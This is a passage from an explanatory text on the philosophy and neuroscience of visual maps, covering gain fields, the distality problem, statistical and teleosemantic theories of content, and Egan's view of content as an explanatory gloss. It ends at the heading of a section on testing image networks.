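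A comparable experiment on gain fields would alter the eye-position signal and see whether the animal misjudged where objects were. Eye movements offer another test if the gain takes time to adjust. Suppose the eyes have just moved from straight ahead to 10° right, but the gain still reflects the old position. A light that now appears at 5° on the retina is at 15° relative to the head, but a readout that uses the outdated gain will place it at 5°. If the animal reached accurately for the light at that moment, it could not be relying on this readout alone.

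### Acting without a map of the scene

The brain may not need to convert positions into head- or world-centred coordinates. In *Perception and action without 3D coordinate frames*, Glennerster and Stazicker argue that perception and action do not generally depend on a representation that places everything visible from one spot along three axes with a single origin. They accept that early visual cortex could be described as using an eye-centred frame, with two dimensions for direction and one for depth. But this frame covers only part of the visible space and moves with the eyes, and they see no convincing evidence that later areas contain similar maps in other frames.

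Their alternative is a very large look-up table. At any moment, the firing rates that might affect the next action form a long list, which includes signals from the senses and about the current goal. The brain stores many such lists as patterns of connection strengths. It compares the current list with each stored one by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products, then selects the best match and produces the output associated with it. For example, someone looking at the pole star who wants to look at Ursa Major needs only a stored association linking that view and goal to the correct eye movement.

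Such a table could also distinguish near objects from far ones without plotting either in three dimensions. When an observer moves sideways, the angles between nearby objects change but those between stars do not. The table could capture this difference by storing associations between head movements and the resulting changes in view.

The table can also solve the problem that the additive population could not. It stores the four combinations of *x* and *e*, and links both of the combinations that add up to 0 to the action "reach straight ahead". If the current state is (−1, +1), comparing it with the identical stored state gives (−1 × −1) + (1 × 1) = 2. The other stored states give 0, 0 and −2, so the correct one has the highest score. The animal reaches straight ahead whenever it should, without a separate stage that computes scene position.

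In such a small example, the two accounts hardly differ. The two stored combinations arguably do the same job as the product units described earlier, and the command to reach could be described as a unit tuned to scene position 0. The accounts differ more when the animal has several things to do. Reaching, looking and ducking could all use one head-centred map, whereas the look-up table needs associations for each goal.

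Glennerster and Stazicker therefore put considerable weight on evidence that people's spatial judgements vary with the task. In one experiment, Svarverud, Gilson and Glennerster (2012) asked people to compare the distances of pairs of objects in a virtual scene that expanded. The judgements were highly repeatable but inconsistent with each other, implying that A was farther than B and B farther than D, but also that A was nearer than C and C nearer than D. No single arrangement of the objects fits all these judgements, which is good evidence against one fixed, general-purpose model of the scene. It doesn't rule out temporary maps, which Glennerster and Stazicker accept for some very specific tasks, or a population of neurons from which the brain reads only an object's direction relative to the head.

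They also accept that gain fields exist, but interpret them more modestly. A neuron that responds best when a stimulus is at a certain retinal position and the eye is at a certain angle detects a combination of two conditions. Such combinations are useful for many purposes, including reducing redundancy in the cortex's output, and need not be a step towards a new coordinate frame. The same applies to neurons in the ventral premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Some respond to touch on the arm and also to objects that approach the same part of the arm, even when the eyes or the arm have moved. These neurons can help the animal protect its arm without belonging to a map that replots the entire visual scene around it.

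Evidence of such replotting would count heavily against their view. One proposed mechanism for converting a body-centred map into a world-centred one uses many copies of the first map, and a head-direction signal selects which copy passes on its contents. Glennerster and Stazicker say that finding this duplication in the brain would falsify their proposal. They also acknowledge that they have not explained how the brain could learn the look-up table or how large the table would have to be.

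They also suggest a behavioural test. A person looks at a fixed dot while a moving pattern appears off to one side, until the visual system adapts to the motion. The person then turns their head but keeps looking at the dot, so the adapted region stays at the same place on the retina and in the room but changes position relative to the head. If some of the adaptation followed the head, the brain would be using a head-centred frame in a task that does not depend on the head's orientation, which would be very hard to explain with the look-up account. Finding no such effect would be less informative, since the brain might contain head-centred neurons that do not adapt to motion.

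## The regress when each stage is read as about the stage before

If a map is about whatever drives it, then V1's map is about the retina, because activity in the retina drives V1. By the same rule, the map in V2, the next visual area, would be about V1, which provides much of its input. V4 receives input from V2, so its map would be about V2. No area's map would be about the scene, however many areas the brain had.

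The rule doesn't even support the retinal reading of V1. Signals from the retina reach V1 through the thalamus, so the rule would make V1 about the thalamus. The retina's output cells would be about other retinal cells, and its receptors would be about light. Higher areas such as V2 also send signals back to V1, so V1 would be partly about V2, and V2 would be about V1.

Accepting that each area simply represents its input would erase a distinction that Sebastián and Artiga discuss in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* When someone sees a red object, their visual state is about the object, while the thought that they are seeing red is about that visual state. Earlier brain states cause both, so a rule based only on the nearest cause would treat both as being about the brain. The rule would also count V2 as correct whenever it matched V1, even if V1's activity was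 a poor guide to the room.

### Causes further out

Philosophers call a related puzzle the distality problem. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates it with the question of what makes a representation about a snake rather than about a snake-shaped impression on the retina. Both are causes of the representation, since the snake causes it by way of the impression.

Choosing the furthest cause would not solve the problem, because the chain continues beyond the snake. The snake's skin reflects light from the sun into the eye. Sebastián and Artiga give the example of a simple detector of red objects, whose causes include the light approaching its receptors and, further back, lycopene, the pigment that makes tomatoes red. The chains behind most visual responses eventually lead back to the same remote causes, such as the formation of the sun, so choosing the furthest cause would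 give all those responses the same content.

The chain also forks. The light from a painted wall depends on both the paint and the lamp, and a rule about distance doesn't determine which branch to follow. Stopping at the snake or the wall requires a reason that doesn't depend only on the order of causes.

### What the equations leave open

Let *r*₁ be the activity in V1 and *r*₂ the activity in V2. Ignoring feedback and noise, the chain is

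*r*₂ = *g*(*r*₁),  *r*₁ = *h*(*x*),  *x* = *p*(*s*, *v*),

where *x* is the retinal image, *s* the scene and *v* the viewing conditions, as before. Substituting each equation into the one before it gives

*r*₂ = *g*(*r*₁) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*p*(*s*, *v*))).

V2's activity can therefore be described as a function of V1's activity, of the image, or of the scene together with the viewing conditions. For example, suppose a V1 cell fires exactly when an edge falls 5° to the right on the retina, and a V2 cell fires exactly when that V1 cell does. If the edge's direction relative to the head is *t* and the eye has turned by *e*, the V2 cell fires exactly when *t* − *e* = 5°. All three descriptions predict its firing perfectly.

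The last description includes gaze, so the scene alone doesn't fix the response, but this doesn't rule out the scene reading. A cell whose response changes with gaze might not represent scene position at all, or it might represent it badly, the way a thermometer in direct sunlight still measures air temperature but reads too high.

Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, faces a similar choice when several variables can be decoded from the same neurons. He proposes that the neurons represent the variable that all the other decoded variables are functions of. When two variables are each a function of the other, he prefers the one whose units belong to a useful scientific theory, so if both position and position squared can be decoded from some neurons, those neurons represent position. This doesn't help to choose between positions on the retina and positions in the scene, because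 scientists use both.

### Statistical theories of content

Since the equations allow several readings, some philosophers and psychologists have turned to probabilities. In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries information about a condition only if the condition is certain given the state. Few brain states could meet that standard, and under it no state could represent something that wasn't there. In later theories, a state represents the candidate with the strongest statistical link to it.

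Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, measures this link between a brain state *R* and a candidate *S* by

log₂ [*P*(*R* and *S*) / (*P*(*R*)*P*(*S*))],

which is positive if the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a companion to their other paper, express the resulting theory as two conditions. *R* represents *S* if:

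- *R* is more probable given *S* than given any other candidate;
- *S* is more probable given *R* than given any other representation.

Suppose one group of neurons fires mainly for dogs but sometimes for wolves, while a second group fires for all mammals. By the first condition, dogs are a better candidate than wolves for what the first group represents. By the second condition, the first group represents dogs better than the second group does, because a dog is more likely to be present when the first group fires. If a wolf sets off the first group, the firing is an error, and Dretske's standard could not allow for such errors.

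Eliasmith's theory is similar. In its first version, a neural response refers to the set of causes on which it statistically depends most strongly across all stimulus conditions. He limits the set to causes so that it excludes coincidences, such as a clock in one city striking twelve as he goes to lunch in another.

These theories fit much laboratory practice. Sebastián and Artiga note that many neuroscientists follow Hubel and Wiesel and take an early visual cell to represent the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly. But experimenters usually compare only stimuli, whereas a general theory of content must also consider earlier brain activity as a candidate for what the cell represents.

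### Why the nearest stage wins

Let *S*, *X*, *R*₁ and *R*₂ stand for the scene, the image, V1's activity and V2's activity, now treated as quantities that vary from moment to moment. Suppose they form a chain

*S* → *X* → *R*₁ → *R*₂,

in which each stage depends on the one before it and otherwise only on independent noise. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then applies to the mutual information between them:

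*I*(*R*₁;*R*₂) ≥ *I*(*X*;*R*₂) ≥ *I*(*S*;*R*₂).

To see why, consider how much *X* and *R*₁ together reveal about *R*₂. One can count what *R*₁ reveals first and then what *X* adds, or start with *X*. The totals must be equal:

*I*(*R*₁;*R*₂) + *I*(*X*;*R*₂|*R*₁) = *I*(*X*;*R*₂) + *I*(*R*₁;*R*₂|*X*).

The image affects V2 only through V1, so once V1's activity is known, the image adds no information about V2, and the second term on the left is 0. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so V2 carries at least as much information about V1 as about the image. The same reasoning applied one stage earlier shows that V2 carries at least as much information about the image as about the scene.

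For a numerical example, suppose a spot is equally often on the left or the right, and each stage copies the side from the one before but gets it wrong one time in ten. (At the first step, an eye movement could put a spot from the left of the room on the side of the retina that normally serves the right.)

| Candidate | How often V2's signal matches it | Information V2 carries about it |
|---|---|---|
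| V1's activity | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Side of the image | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| Side of the scene | 76% | 0.20 bits |

If no stage made errors, V2 would carry 1 bit about each candidate, so the rule would produce a tie. In a simple chain, the rule can never rank the scene above every other candidate.

The theorem concerns averages over all the values of a variable, whereas Usher's theory compares particular states. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove a corresponding result for particular states. Suppose a dog (*D*) causes a retinal state (*C*), which raises the probability of a belief (*B*), and the dog makes no further difference to the belief once it is settled whether *C* occurs. Then

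*P*(*B*|*D*) = *P*(*B*|*C*)*P*(*C*|*D*) + *P*(*B*|not *C*)*P*(not *C*|*D*).

This is a weighted average of *P*(*B*|*C*) and the smaller *P*(*B*|not *C*), so it can't exceed *P*(*B*|*C*). For example, suppose dogs produce the retinal state 80% of the time, and the belief occurs 90% of the time with that state and 5% of the time without it. The probability of the belief is then 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73 given a dog, and 0.9 given the retinal state. Usher's first condition therefore favours the retinal state.

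Artiga and Sebastián call this the "wrong distality attribution problem". Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. A face also activates cells in the thalamus, and the region's firing will normally depend more closely on those cells than on the face. The theory would then imply that the region represents activity in the thalamus.

### Can a statistical theory avoid the nearest stage?

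Eliasmith recognised that his first version led to "a kind of solipsism", because a neural response probably depends most strongly on other neurons. His final version therefore counts only causes that are outside the nervous system and are not part of the account of its internal computations.

Sebastián and Artiga object that this restriction seems to have no justification except that it removes the problem. It may also be circular, since on some views one can't say what a system computes without first knowing what its states represent. And it excludes too much. Some theories of consciousness hold that a person consciously sees red only if one brain state represents another. Those theories may be false, but a definition of representation should not rule them out in advance.

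The restriction also does not establish the scene reading. Once V1's activity is excluded, the next candidate is the image, because *I*(*X*;*R*₂) is at least as large as *I*(*S*;*R*₂). In a simple chain, V2, V4 and the face area would all be about the pattern of light on the retina. Artiga and Sebastián likewise point out that excluding brain states would still leave photons as candidates.

Another reply appeals to constancy. Suppose a red object moves through three equally common kinds of lighting. The object produces a different early pattern of activity in each (A, B or C), but always the same later response. Given that response, each pattern has only about a one in three chance of having occurred, while a red object is very likely to be present. The object therefore seems a better candidate than any one pattern for what the later response is about.

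Sebastián and Artiga answer that one should compare the object with the combined condition "A or B or C". If the later response always depends on one of these patterns, it is linked at least as strongly to the combined condition as to the object. The data-processing inequality already covers this case, because *R*₁ includes every pattern V1 can produce. A defender could reject "A or B or C" as an unnatural candidate, but would then need a standard of naturalness other than the probabilities.

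Roche and Sober show that choosing the candidate with the highest probability given the response can select the object over its nearer causes. But this rule can't choose "a dog" over "a dog or a distant fox", which is always at least as probable, so mistaking a fox for a dog would not count as an error. They examined eight basic rules, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. None could both choose the right distance and allow for this kind of mistake, although Roche and Sober see some promise in another kind of reply to the problem.

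Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, proposes that a representation is about whichever item in the environment it shares the most mutual information with. Heemskerk uses the system's function to narrow the candidates to those that could help explain an ability such as recognising faces. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that a statistical theory can account for error without appealing to biological functions. Even if it can, the theory still needs a way to exclude nearer causes.

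### When another signal joins the chain

The inequality applies only if everything that links the scene to V2 passes through the image and V1. Sebastián and Artiga describe a case in which a similar condition fails. Normally, a red object causes a visual state, which causes the thought "I am seeing red". Suppose something else that happens to be common wherever there are red objects can cause this thought without the visual state. The thought may then occur when a red object is present but the visual system has missed it. If this happens often enough, the thought will depend more strongly on red objects than on the visual state.

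A signal about eye position can break the visual chain in a similar way. A later stage might receive retinal position from V1 and gaze from elsewhere, as neurons with gain fields in area 7a seem to do. Even when V1's activity is known, an object's direction relative to the head can then help predict the later stage's activity, because that direction also provides information about gaze.

In the earlier example with two retinal positions and two gazes, a later stage that signals the sum of retinal position and gaze carries 1.5 bits about scene position but only 0.5 bits about retinal position. The unit that fires only when scene position is 0 carries information about scene position but none about retinal position alone.

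The scene is still no better a candidate than the later stage's complete input, because scene position affects that stage only through the V1 and eye-position signals together. The inequality applies again if one treats the two signals as a single variable. In the example, the stage carries 1.5 bits about the pair, the same as about scene position. If the signals sometimes contained errors about retinal position or gaze, the stage would carry more about the pair than about scene position. An eye-position signal can reverse the ranking of retinal and scene position, but a purely statistical rule could still select the neural input. The reversal matters more if one accepts Eliasmith's restriction to causes outside the nervous system, because that rules out the neural input and leaves scene position ranked above retinal position.

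### Describing one area in terms of another

It can still be useful to describe V2 in terms of V1. In *Connective field modeling*, Haak, Winawer and colleagues (2012) developed a way to do this with fMRI. A population receptive field model predicts the signal in a block of tissue from the stimulus, whereas a connective field model predicts it from the signals in a patch of another cortical area. For a block in V2, researchers look for the patch of V1 whose combined activity best predicts the block's signal. The result is a position on the V1 surface, which can be given in millimetres of cortex.

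*Cortical connective field estimates from resting state fMRI activity* applies the method to scans of people at rest. The researchers estimated how activity in V2 and V3 depended on activity in V1. They could also use a receptive field map of V1 to translate the results into positions in the visual field, and so reconstruct visual field maps from resting activity. For example, if the best V1 patch for a V2 block responds to points 5° to the right of the gaze, they assign the block the same position.

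The V2 block therefore has a position on V1 and a position in the visual field, and both descriptions can be accurate. Its response can be written as *g*(*r*₁) or *g*(*h*(*x*)), respectively. The first form is better for studying how one area combines signals from another, such as how large a patch of V1 contributes to each block of V2. But a good fit shows only that V1's activity predicts V2's, not that V2 represents places on V1, just as a good receptive field fit doesn't show that V2 represents places on the retina.

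Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that descriptions of what a system represents can help scientists even without a definition of representation. One example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion. The astronomical model helps them understand how the parts interact, whether or not the device represents the moon in a philosopher's sense. On this view, neuroscientists can describe V2 by positions on V1 for one purpose and by positions in the scene for another. To claim that only one of these is the content of V2's map, they need a further criterion, such as how later processes use V2's activity.

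## Choosing what a map is about: constancy, downstream use and biological function

Philosophers have proposed criteria that go beyond statistics to rule out the nearer causes of a brain state as what the state is about. Some depend on whether the state stays the same when the image changes. Others depend on what natural selection favoured the state for, or on what must be true for later processes to use it successfully.

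### The doorbell and the eardrum

The sound of a doorbell at a listener's ear normally guarantees that the bell is ringing, and the ringing guarantees that someone is pressing the button. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, concludes that the sound carries both pieces of information, one nested in the other. People nevertheless say they hear the bell rather than the button.

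His 1981 book explains this with the rule that a state primarily represents the item through which it carries its information about the others. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* describes his test of breaking the link between two candidates. If a short circuit makes the bell ring at random, the sound still carries information about the bell but not about the button. The information about the button must therefore have depended on the bell, so the listener hears the bell. If the button were rusty and squeaked, the listener could hear the button even with the bell disconnected.

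The rule excludes causes that are too distant, but not causes that are too near. If a recording of the bell is played through headphones, the listener's experience still carries information about the vibrating eardrum but not about a bell, so the rule implies that people hear their eardrums. In vision, a prism breaks the link between an edge's direction and where its image falls, so the rule favours the retinal image.

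Dretske saw this problem and replied that experience often stays the same while the stimulation changes. A plate can keep looking the same size while its image shrinks, so the experience doesn't carry information about any particular image size. In a comment on the same post, Dan Ryder makes the objection that Sebastián and Artiga raise against statistical theories, that a list of all the possible images would fit at least as well. Always preferring a single item to a list would not solve the problem, because some contents are lists, such as jade, which is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite.

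Dretske's other reply contrasts beliefs with the readings of a voltmeter. Voltage can move the pointer only through a current, a magnetic field and a twisting force, so the pointer's position carries information about all of them. But someone can learn of a death from a newspaper, from a friend or by witnessing it, and the resulting belief doesn't carry information about which. A V1 edge cell is more like the voltmeter, because light can drive it only through one patch of retina. Light can drive a real-position cell through many patches, since an object in one direction from the head stimulates different parts of the retina as the eyes turn.

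### What the toad's cells are for

Other theories appeal to biological function. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) describes the usual account, on which a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that led natural selection to favour it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't. Similarly, a brain state could have the function of indicating a worm but sometimes occur when there is no worm, and it would then be wrong.

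Function alone does not determine whether a state represents something at the sensor or something farther away. By 1986, Dretske had adopted a functional theory, and he illustrated the difficulty with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide the bacteria down to the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their death. This is an error if the function of the bacteria's magnets is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

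The philosopher Karen Neander's rule is that a sensory state represents whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to. Her main example is the toad's T5(2) cells, midbrain cells whose activity usually leads the toad to catch prey. They respond to worms and to worm-shaped cardboard moving in the right way, but not to food of the wrong shape. Neander therefore says they represent a small, elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, rather than a worm or food.

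This tells us which property of the worm the cells represent, if they represent the worm at all. But the toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped retinal images. Selection favoured both responses, so the system has both functions. Neander therefore adds a second rule: if the first rule gives several candidates, the state represents only the most distal one. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020) state this as the Distality Principle in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*.

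This principle may seem designed only to produce the desired answer, and some critics doubt that it is consistent with the rest of the theory. Neander defends it by arguing that selection favoured responding to the image because this was a way of responding to the worm, and not the reverse. If that is right, the toad's evolutionary history gives us a reason to choose the worm.

However, the principle may select something too distant. The philosopher Peter Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. Responding to red is then a means of responding to potassium, so under this principle the toad's cells would represent potassium. But Neander wanted such cells to represent visible properties.

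The Distality Principle favours the scene reading of early feature maps. Neander allows a system of states to represent external items if it has the function of mirroring the similarities and differences among them. A retinotopic map mirrors both positions on the retina and directions in front of the eye, so mirroring alone doesn't determine which of the two it represents. The principle would pick the directions, provided that selection favoured the map for responding to things in those directions.

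Neander's theory has more trouble explaining how sensory states represent distance. It requires that what a sensory state represents be causally relevant to producing that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ganson's objection that some visual cues are statistically but not causally related to distance. A state produced from such cues would not count as representing distance under Neander's theory.

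### Constancy as a guide to content

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps Neander's starting point but replaces her Distality Principle with an appeal to constancy. On his rule, a state produced by a constancy mechanism represents its normal cause, the kind of thing that was always present when the mechanism worked in the way that led selection to favour it. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* quotes an example in which the toad's cells respond to an object 1 cm tall whether its image is 2° or 32° high, which corresponds to distances of about 29 cm and less than 2 cm. The object's height stays the same while the size of its image varies.

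Ryder's problem also arises here, because one of a list of image sizes is always present too. Schulte therefore adds that a state represents its most natural normal cause, the one least like a list. If two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate one, so the imaginary toad's cells represent red rather than potassium.

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Justin Garson argues that Schulte hasn't justified the focus on constancy, because his reasoning works for any mechanism that turns many different inputs into the same state, including one that lets an animal detect a rattlesnake by sight, sound or touch. Schulte could reply that he is explaining only perception within a single sense, but Garson thinks a more general theory is better. Restricting the theory to one sense does little harm if the question is about visual maps.

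Garson also thinks the naturalness condition is ad hoc, and prefers a solution Dretske proposed in 1986. Suppose a kangaroo rat can recognise rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can learn to recognise them by smell. It may learn other signs later, so no fixed list of stimuli captures what its snake-detecting state is for. All the signs have the snake in common. Garson adds that the choice between a red speck and a potassium-rich snack concerns which property of an object the state represents, not how distant its content is.

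In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms fail. He argues that the Dretskean alternative has an empirical problem and a problem with response functions that change. Learning does raise both kinds of difficulty. Some sensory systems are innate, and a theory that requires learning could not explain how their states represent distant things. And if the rat learns a new sign, one could say that the state's function has changed, rather than that the state was always about snakes. Ryder makes a similar point about concepts, whose content can change as people learn to distinguish mass from weight.

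How Schulte's condition applies to real-position cells depends on which descriptions count as natural. Suppose one of these cells responds best to objects 5° to the right of the head's midline. The object can fall 15° to the right on the retina when gaze is 10° to the left, 5° to the right when gaze is straight ahead, or 5° to the left when gaze is 10° to the right. A single description covers all such pairs: "retinal position and gaze add up to 5°". So although a list of the pairs looks much less natural than "5° to the right of the head", Schulte's condition favours the scene reading only if there is some other reason to consider the sum less natural than the direction.

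Balthazar also shows that the rule depends on which conditions a species encountered. If a mechanism could correct for changes in lighting but the lighting never changed while selection was shaping the mechanism, the same retinal stimulation would always have accompanied the object. That stimulation would then also be a normal cause, even though the mechanism was capable of constancy. The same would apply to a mechanism that could correct for eye movements in an animal whose eyes never moved.

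His main challenge concerns colour. The light that reaches the eye is the product of the illumination, the surface's reflectance and the fraction of light that the air or other medium lets through. If the air is clear and the illumination is 100 units, white paper that reflects 80% of the light sends 80 units towards the eye. In light a quarter as strong, the paper sends 20 units, the same amount as a grey card that reflects 20% sends in the brighter light. To see the paper as white in both cases, the visual system has to separate the effects of surface and lighting.

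Balthazar argues that even then, some form of stimulation is always present along with the surface colour, so the content remains indeterminate. For example, if the white paper lies next to the grey card, it sends four times as much light as the card in either illumination. This ratio is present in the retinal image and is at least as simple as the surface property. Surface colour isn't clearly the more natural candidate either, because surfaces with different physical make-ups can look the same shade. The challenge is weaker for position, because the image alone often doesn't specify an object's direction relative to the head. An alternative earlier in the causal chain would have to include a signal about gaze as well as the image.

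### Perception or mere registration

The philosopher Tyler Burge uses constancy to distinguish perceiving the world from merely registering stimulation. He defines constancies, as quoted in Green's *Structure Constancy*, as "capacities systematically to represent a particular or an attribute as the same" when the stimulation varies significantly. On this view, a cell that signals only where light falls has no perceptual content. Balthazar reads Schulte as holding a similar view, that only states produced by constancy mechanisms are perceptual representations.

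Green distinguishes two senses in which perception can represent an attribute "as the same". In the weak sense, perception assigns the same property to something under different conditions. In the strong sense, it also represents the property as shared or unchanged. A cell that responds to the same direction relative to the head at two gaze positions is evidence of the weak kind of representation. The strong kind would require some way of comparing the two occasions.

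Constancy also requires a response to change when the relevant property of the scene changes, not just to stay the same when the input differs. Complex cells, which are common in V1, respond to a suitably oriented edge almost anywhere in their receptive field. Their response stays the same when the image shifts slightly, even if it shifts because the edge moved in the room, so it does not track the edge's position. By contrast, the gravity-aligned cells that Emonds and colleagues recorded can keep their preferred orientation when the animal tilts and still respond differently when the object turns.

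One objection is that constancy mechanisms may not be enough to create representation. A motorised camera could add its angle of rotation to an object's pixel position and get a direction that stays the same as the camera turns, but few people would say that it perceives the object. If registering stimulation isn't perception, it is unclear why adding two registered signals should be. Burge's supporters could reply that the constant direction helps explain behaviour that the separate signals do not, such as reaching to one place despite different images. But this reply makes representation depend partly on how the animal uses the constant direction.

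### What later processes need

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation stands for the condition that must hold for the systems using it to succeed in the way that led selection to favour them. For example, when a beaver splashes its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash means that there is danger there and then.

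The rule gives a direct answer to the distality problem. When a frog's visual system signals prey, the mechanism that shoots out the tongue succeeds only if there is food at the signalled place. A retinal image or reflected light can't feed the frog, so the signal means "food there".

The content of the frog's signal can be limited to conditions specific to that signal. This excludes oxygen and gravity, which the tongue needs to work but which are present whether or not the frog sees prey. An infected fly is a harder case, because eating it could harm the frog. Millikan replies that the content cannot be "uninfected food", because nothing in the stimulation that reaches the frog's visual system indicates whether a fly is infected. This reply makes content depend on both the system that produces the signal and the signal's users.

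Neander and Schulte object that Millikan's rule doesn't fit the science of perception. Vision researchers usually suppose that the visual system first represents surface features, then uses them to infer deeper properties such as being food. Under Millikan's rule, the frog could represent food without first representing something small, dark and moving. If the rule also applies to earlier stages, though, the frog's edge detectors need not represent food, because later visual processes may use them differently.

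For visual maps, the rule can give different answers for different users. Suppose a prism bends the light from an edge straight ahead so that it arrives as if from 5° to the right. Turning the eye 5° to the right still centres the edge's image on the retina, but a hand that reaches 5° to the right misses the edge. Successful centring depends on where the image falls, while successful reaching depends on where the edge is. A V1 cell that contributes to both actions could therefore have two contents. Someone who wanted a single content might say that animals look at things in order to deal with them, so even an eye movement succeeds only if it helps the animal deal with the object.

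Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory suits such interconnected systems better because it does not require a clear division between a producer and its users. It applies when a system reliably achieves an outcome across a range of inputs and conditions, and natural selection, learning or past survival has stabilised that outcome. A part of the system represents a feature of the environment if the system achieves the outcome by exploiting a relation between that part and the feature. The relation could be a correlation, or a match between the structure of a map and that of the world.

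Critics object that Shea's conditions are too easy to satisfy. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that the account in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* also has an unrecognised pragmatic element, because it depends partly on what researchers want to explain. For V1, researchers may indeed have to decide whether to explain centring an image or reaching an object.

### Content as an explanatory gloss

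Egan accepts such pragmatic choices as a normal part of describing content. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she denies that a special relation has to connect a brain state with what it is about. She also denies that content is essential to the state, since a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none. She calls content a "gloss", a description that helps connect a scientific theory with what people want it to explain.

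Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, explains that Egan separates this gloss from the "theory proper", which specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it does so, and which features of the world its states normally vary with. Marr's edge detector, for example, computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. It blurs an array of light levels, then measures how sharply their slope changes from place to place. The mathematics is the same whether one calls the result a change in the image or the edge of a table. Both descriptions can be correct, but "a change in the image" is more useful for explaining why shadows trigger the detector, and "the edge of a table" for explaining how an animal avoids the table.

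In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies object that content can't be a mere gloss if researchers need it to find the neural states. Researchers find these states by looking for activity that correlates with a feature they already suspect the brain represents. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan responds that such a feature is a real part of the theory, but is not yet content. A researcher might start by supposing that V1 cells represent edges, investigate what makes them fire, and then revise the description. The initial assumption was useful, but this does not show that the cells have that content essentially.

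Heemskerk argues that some contents are more than a researcher's gloss. Activity in a face-processing area varies with faces, but also with face-like shapes and two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a researcher may choose "face" as the content because it best conveys why the work matters. Heemskerk uses a study by Chang and Tsao (2017) to argue that the brain's own ability to distinguish faces and decode the resulting activity limits which content the researcher can choose. He also proposes a test: content is part of the explanation only if changing it would change what the system does or how it does it.

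On this test, Egan's view is more plausible for some choices than others. With a given eye and normal optics, relabelling a V1 cell's position from a spot on the retina to the corresponding eye-centred direction doesn't affect what the animal does, so researchers can choose either gloss. But replacing retinal position with head-centred direction in a later stage changes where the animal will reach when its eyes turn, so researchers have to find out which position that stage uses.

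### Verdicts on three cells

The table applies each rule only to position and leaves out causes within the nervous system. The gain-field cell has a retinal receptive field, and the strength of its response varies with gaze.

| Rule | V1 edge cell | Parietal gain-field cell | Parietal real-position cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary representation, with constancy | spot on the retina | spot on the retina, with gaze affecting strength | head-centred direction |
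| Function of the producer, most distal candidate | eye-centred direction | eye-centred direction for the cell; head-centred direction for a population with that function | head-centred direction |
| Constancy and naturalness | no scene position | no scene position for the cell alone | head-centred direction, if it is more natural than the sum of retinal position and gaze |
| Needs of later processes | place in the image for centring it; direction of the edge for reaching | depends on what the later stage uses the population for | head-centred direction, if it guides action |
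| Constancy as the test of perception | registers a retinal position | registers a retinal position and contributes to constancy | could help perceive a head-centred direction |
| Explanatory gloss | either reading, depending on the question | retinal for the cell's tuning; head-centred for what the population makes available | usually head-centred direction |

The rules give largely the same result for the real-position cell, although some add conditions. None of them supports a world-centred reading based on eye movements alone, and they give little reason to treat a single gain-field cell as representing a scene position. A population of these cells could represent one, but Millikan and Shea would require that some later process use the population that way.

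The greatest disagreement is over the V1 edge cell. By Neander's rule the cell represents a direction in the scene, while by Burge's it doesn't perceive a position at all. If a prism shifts the edge's image onto the cell's receptive field, the cell's response is an error for Neander but a correct registration for Burge. Egan would allow either description.

### An order for deciding

The rules draw on different kinds of evidence, and researchers can collect the easiest kind first:

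1. **Find out what the state varies with when viewing conditions change.** Move the eyes, head or object, or change the lighting, and compare the tuning curves for each candidate. A receptive field that moves fully with the eyes rules out head-centred and world-centred tuning, but not an eye-centred direction. If the tuning follows a property of the object, check whether a ratio or other pattern in the image could explain it.

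2. **Find out what later stages do with the state.** For example, if activating the same cells at two gaze directions makes the animal reach to the same place relative to its head, a later stage probably treats the activity as a head-centred direction. If one process uses the activity for looking and another for reaching, report the content separately for each. Without evidence of use, the claim should be only that the information is available.

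3. **Specify what would make the state wrong.** Choose a case in which the readings disagree, such as the prism, and look for signs that the animal corrects the error. People who put on prism glasses initially reach to the wrong place, but their aim improves with practice. Their nervous system therefore treats the displaced reach as an error. This does not make the V1 response an error, because the correction could occur in a later stage that converts visual position into a reach. To attribute the error to V1's map, one would need evidence that the map itself changes, or that its function is to indicate the edge's true direction. If the evidence still fits both readings, the choice between them depends on what the researcher is trying to explain.

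## Testing feature maps in image networks

Image networks are easier to test than brains because an experimenter can record every unit, render any scene, turn the camera by an exact angle and change any part of the network's activity. However, engineers choose the layout of a network's maps, so an orderly map is weaker evidence than it would be in the cortex.

### Position in a convolutional network

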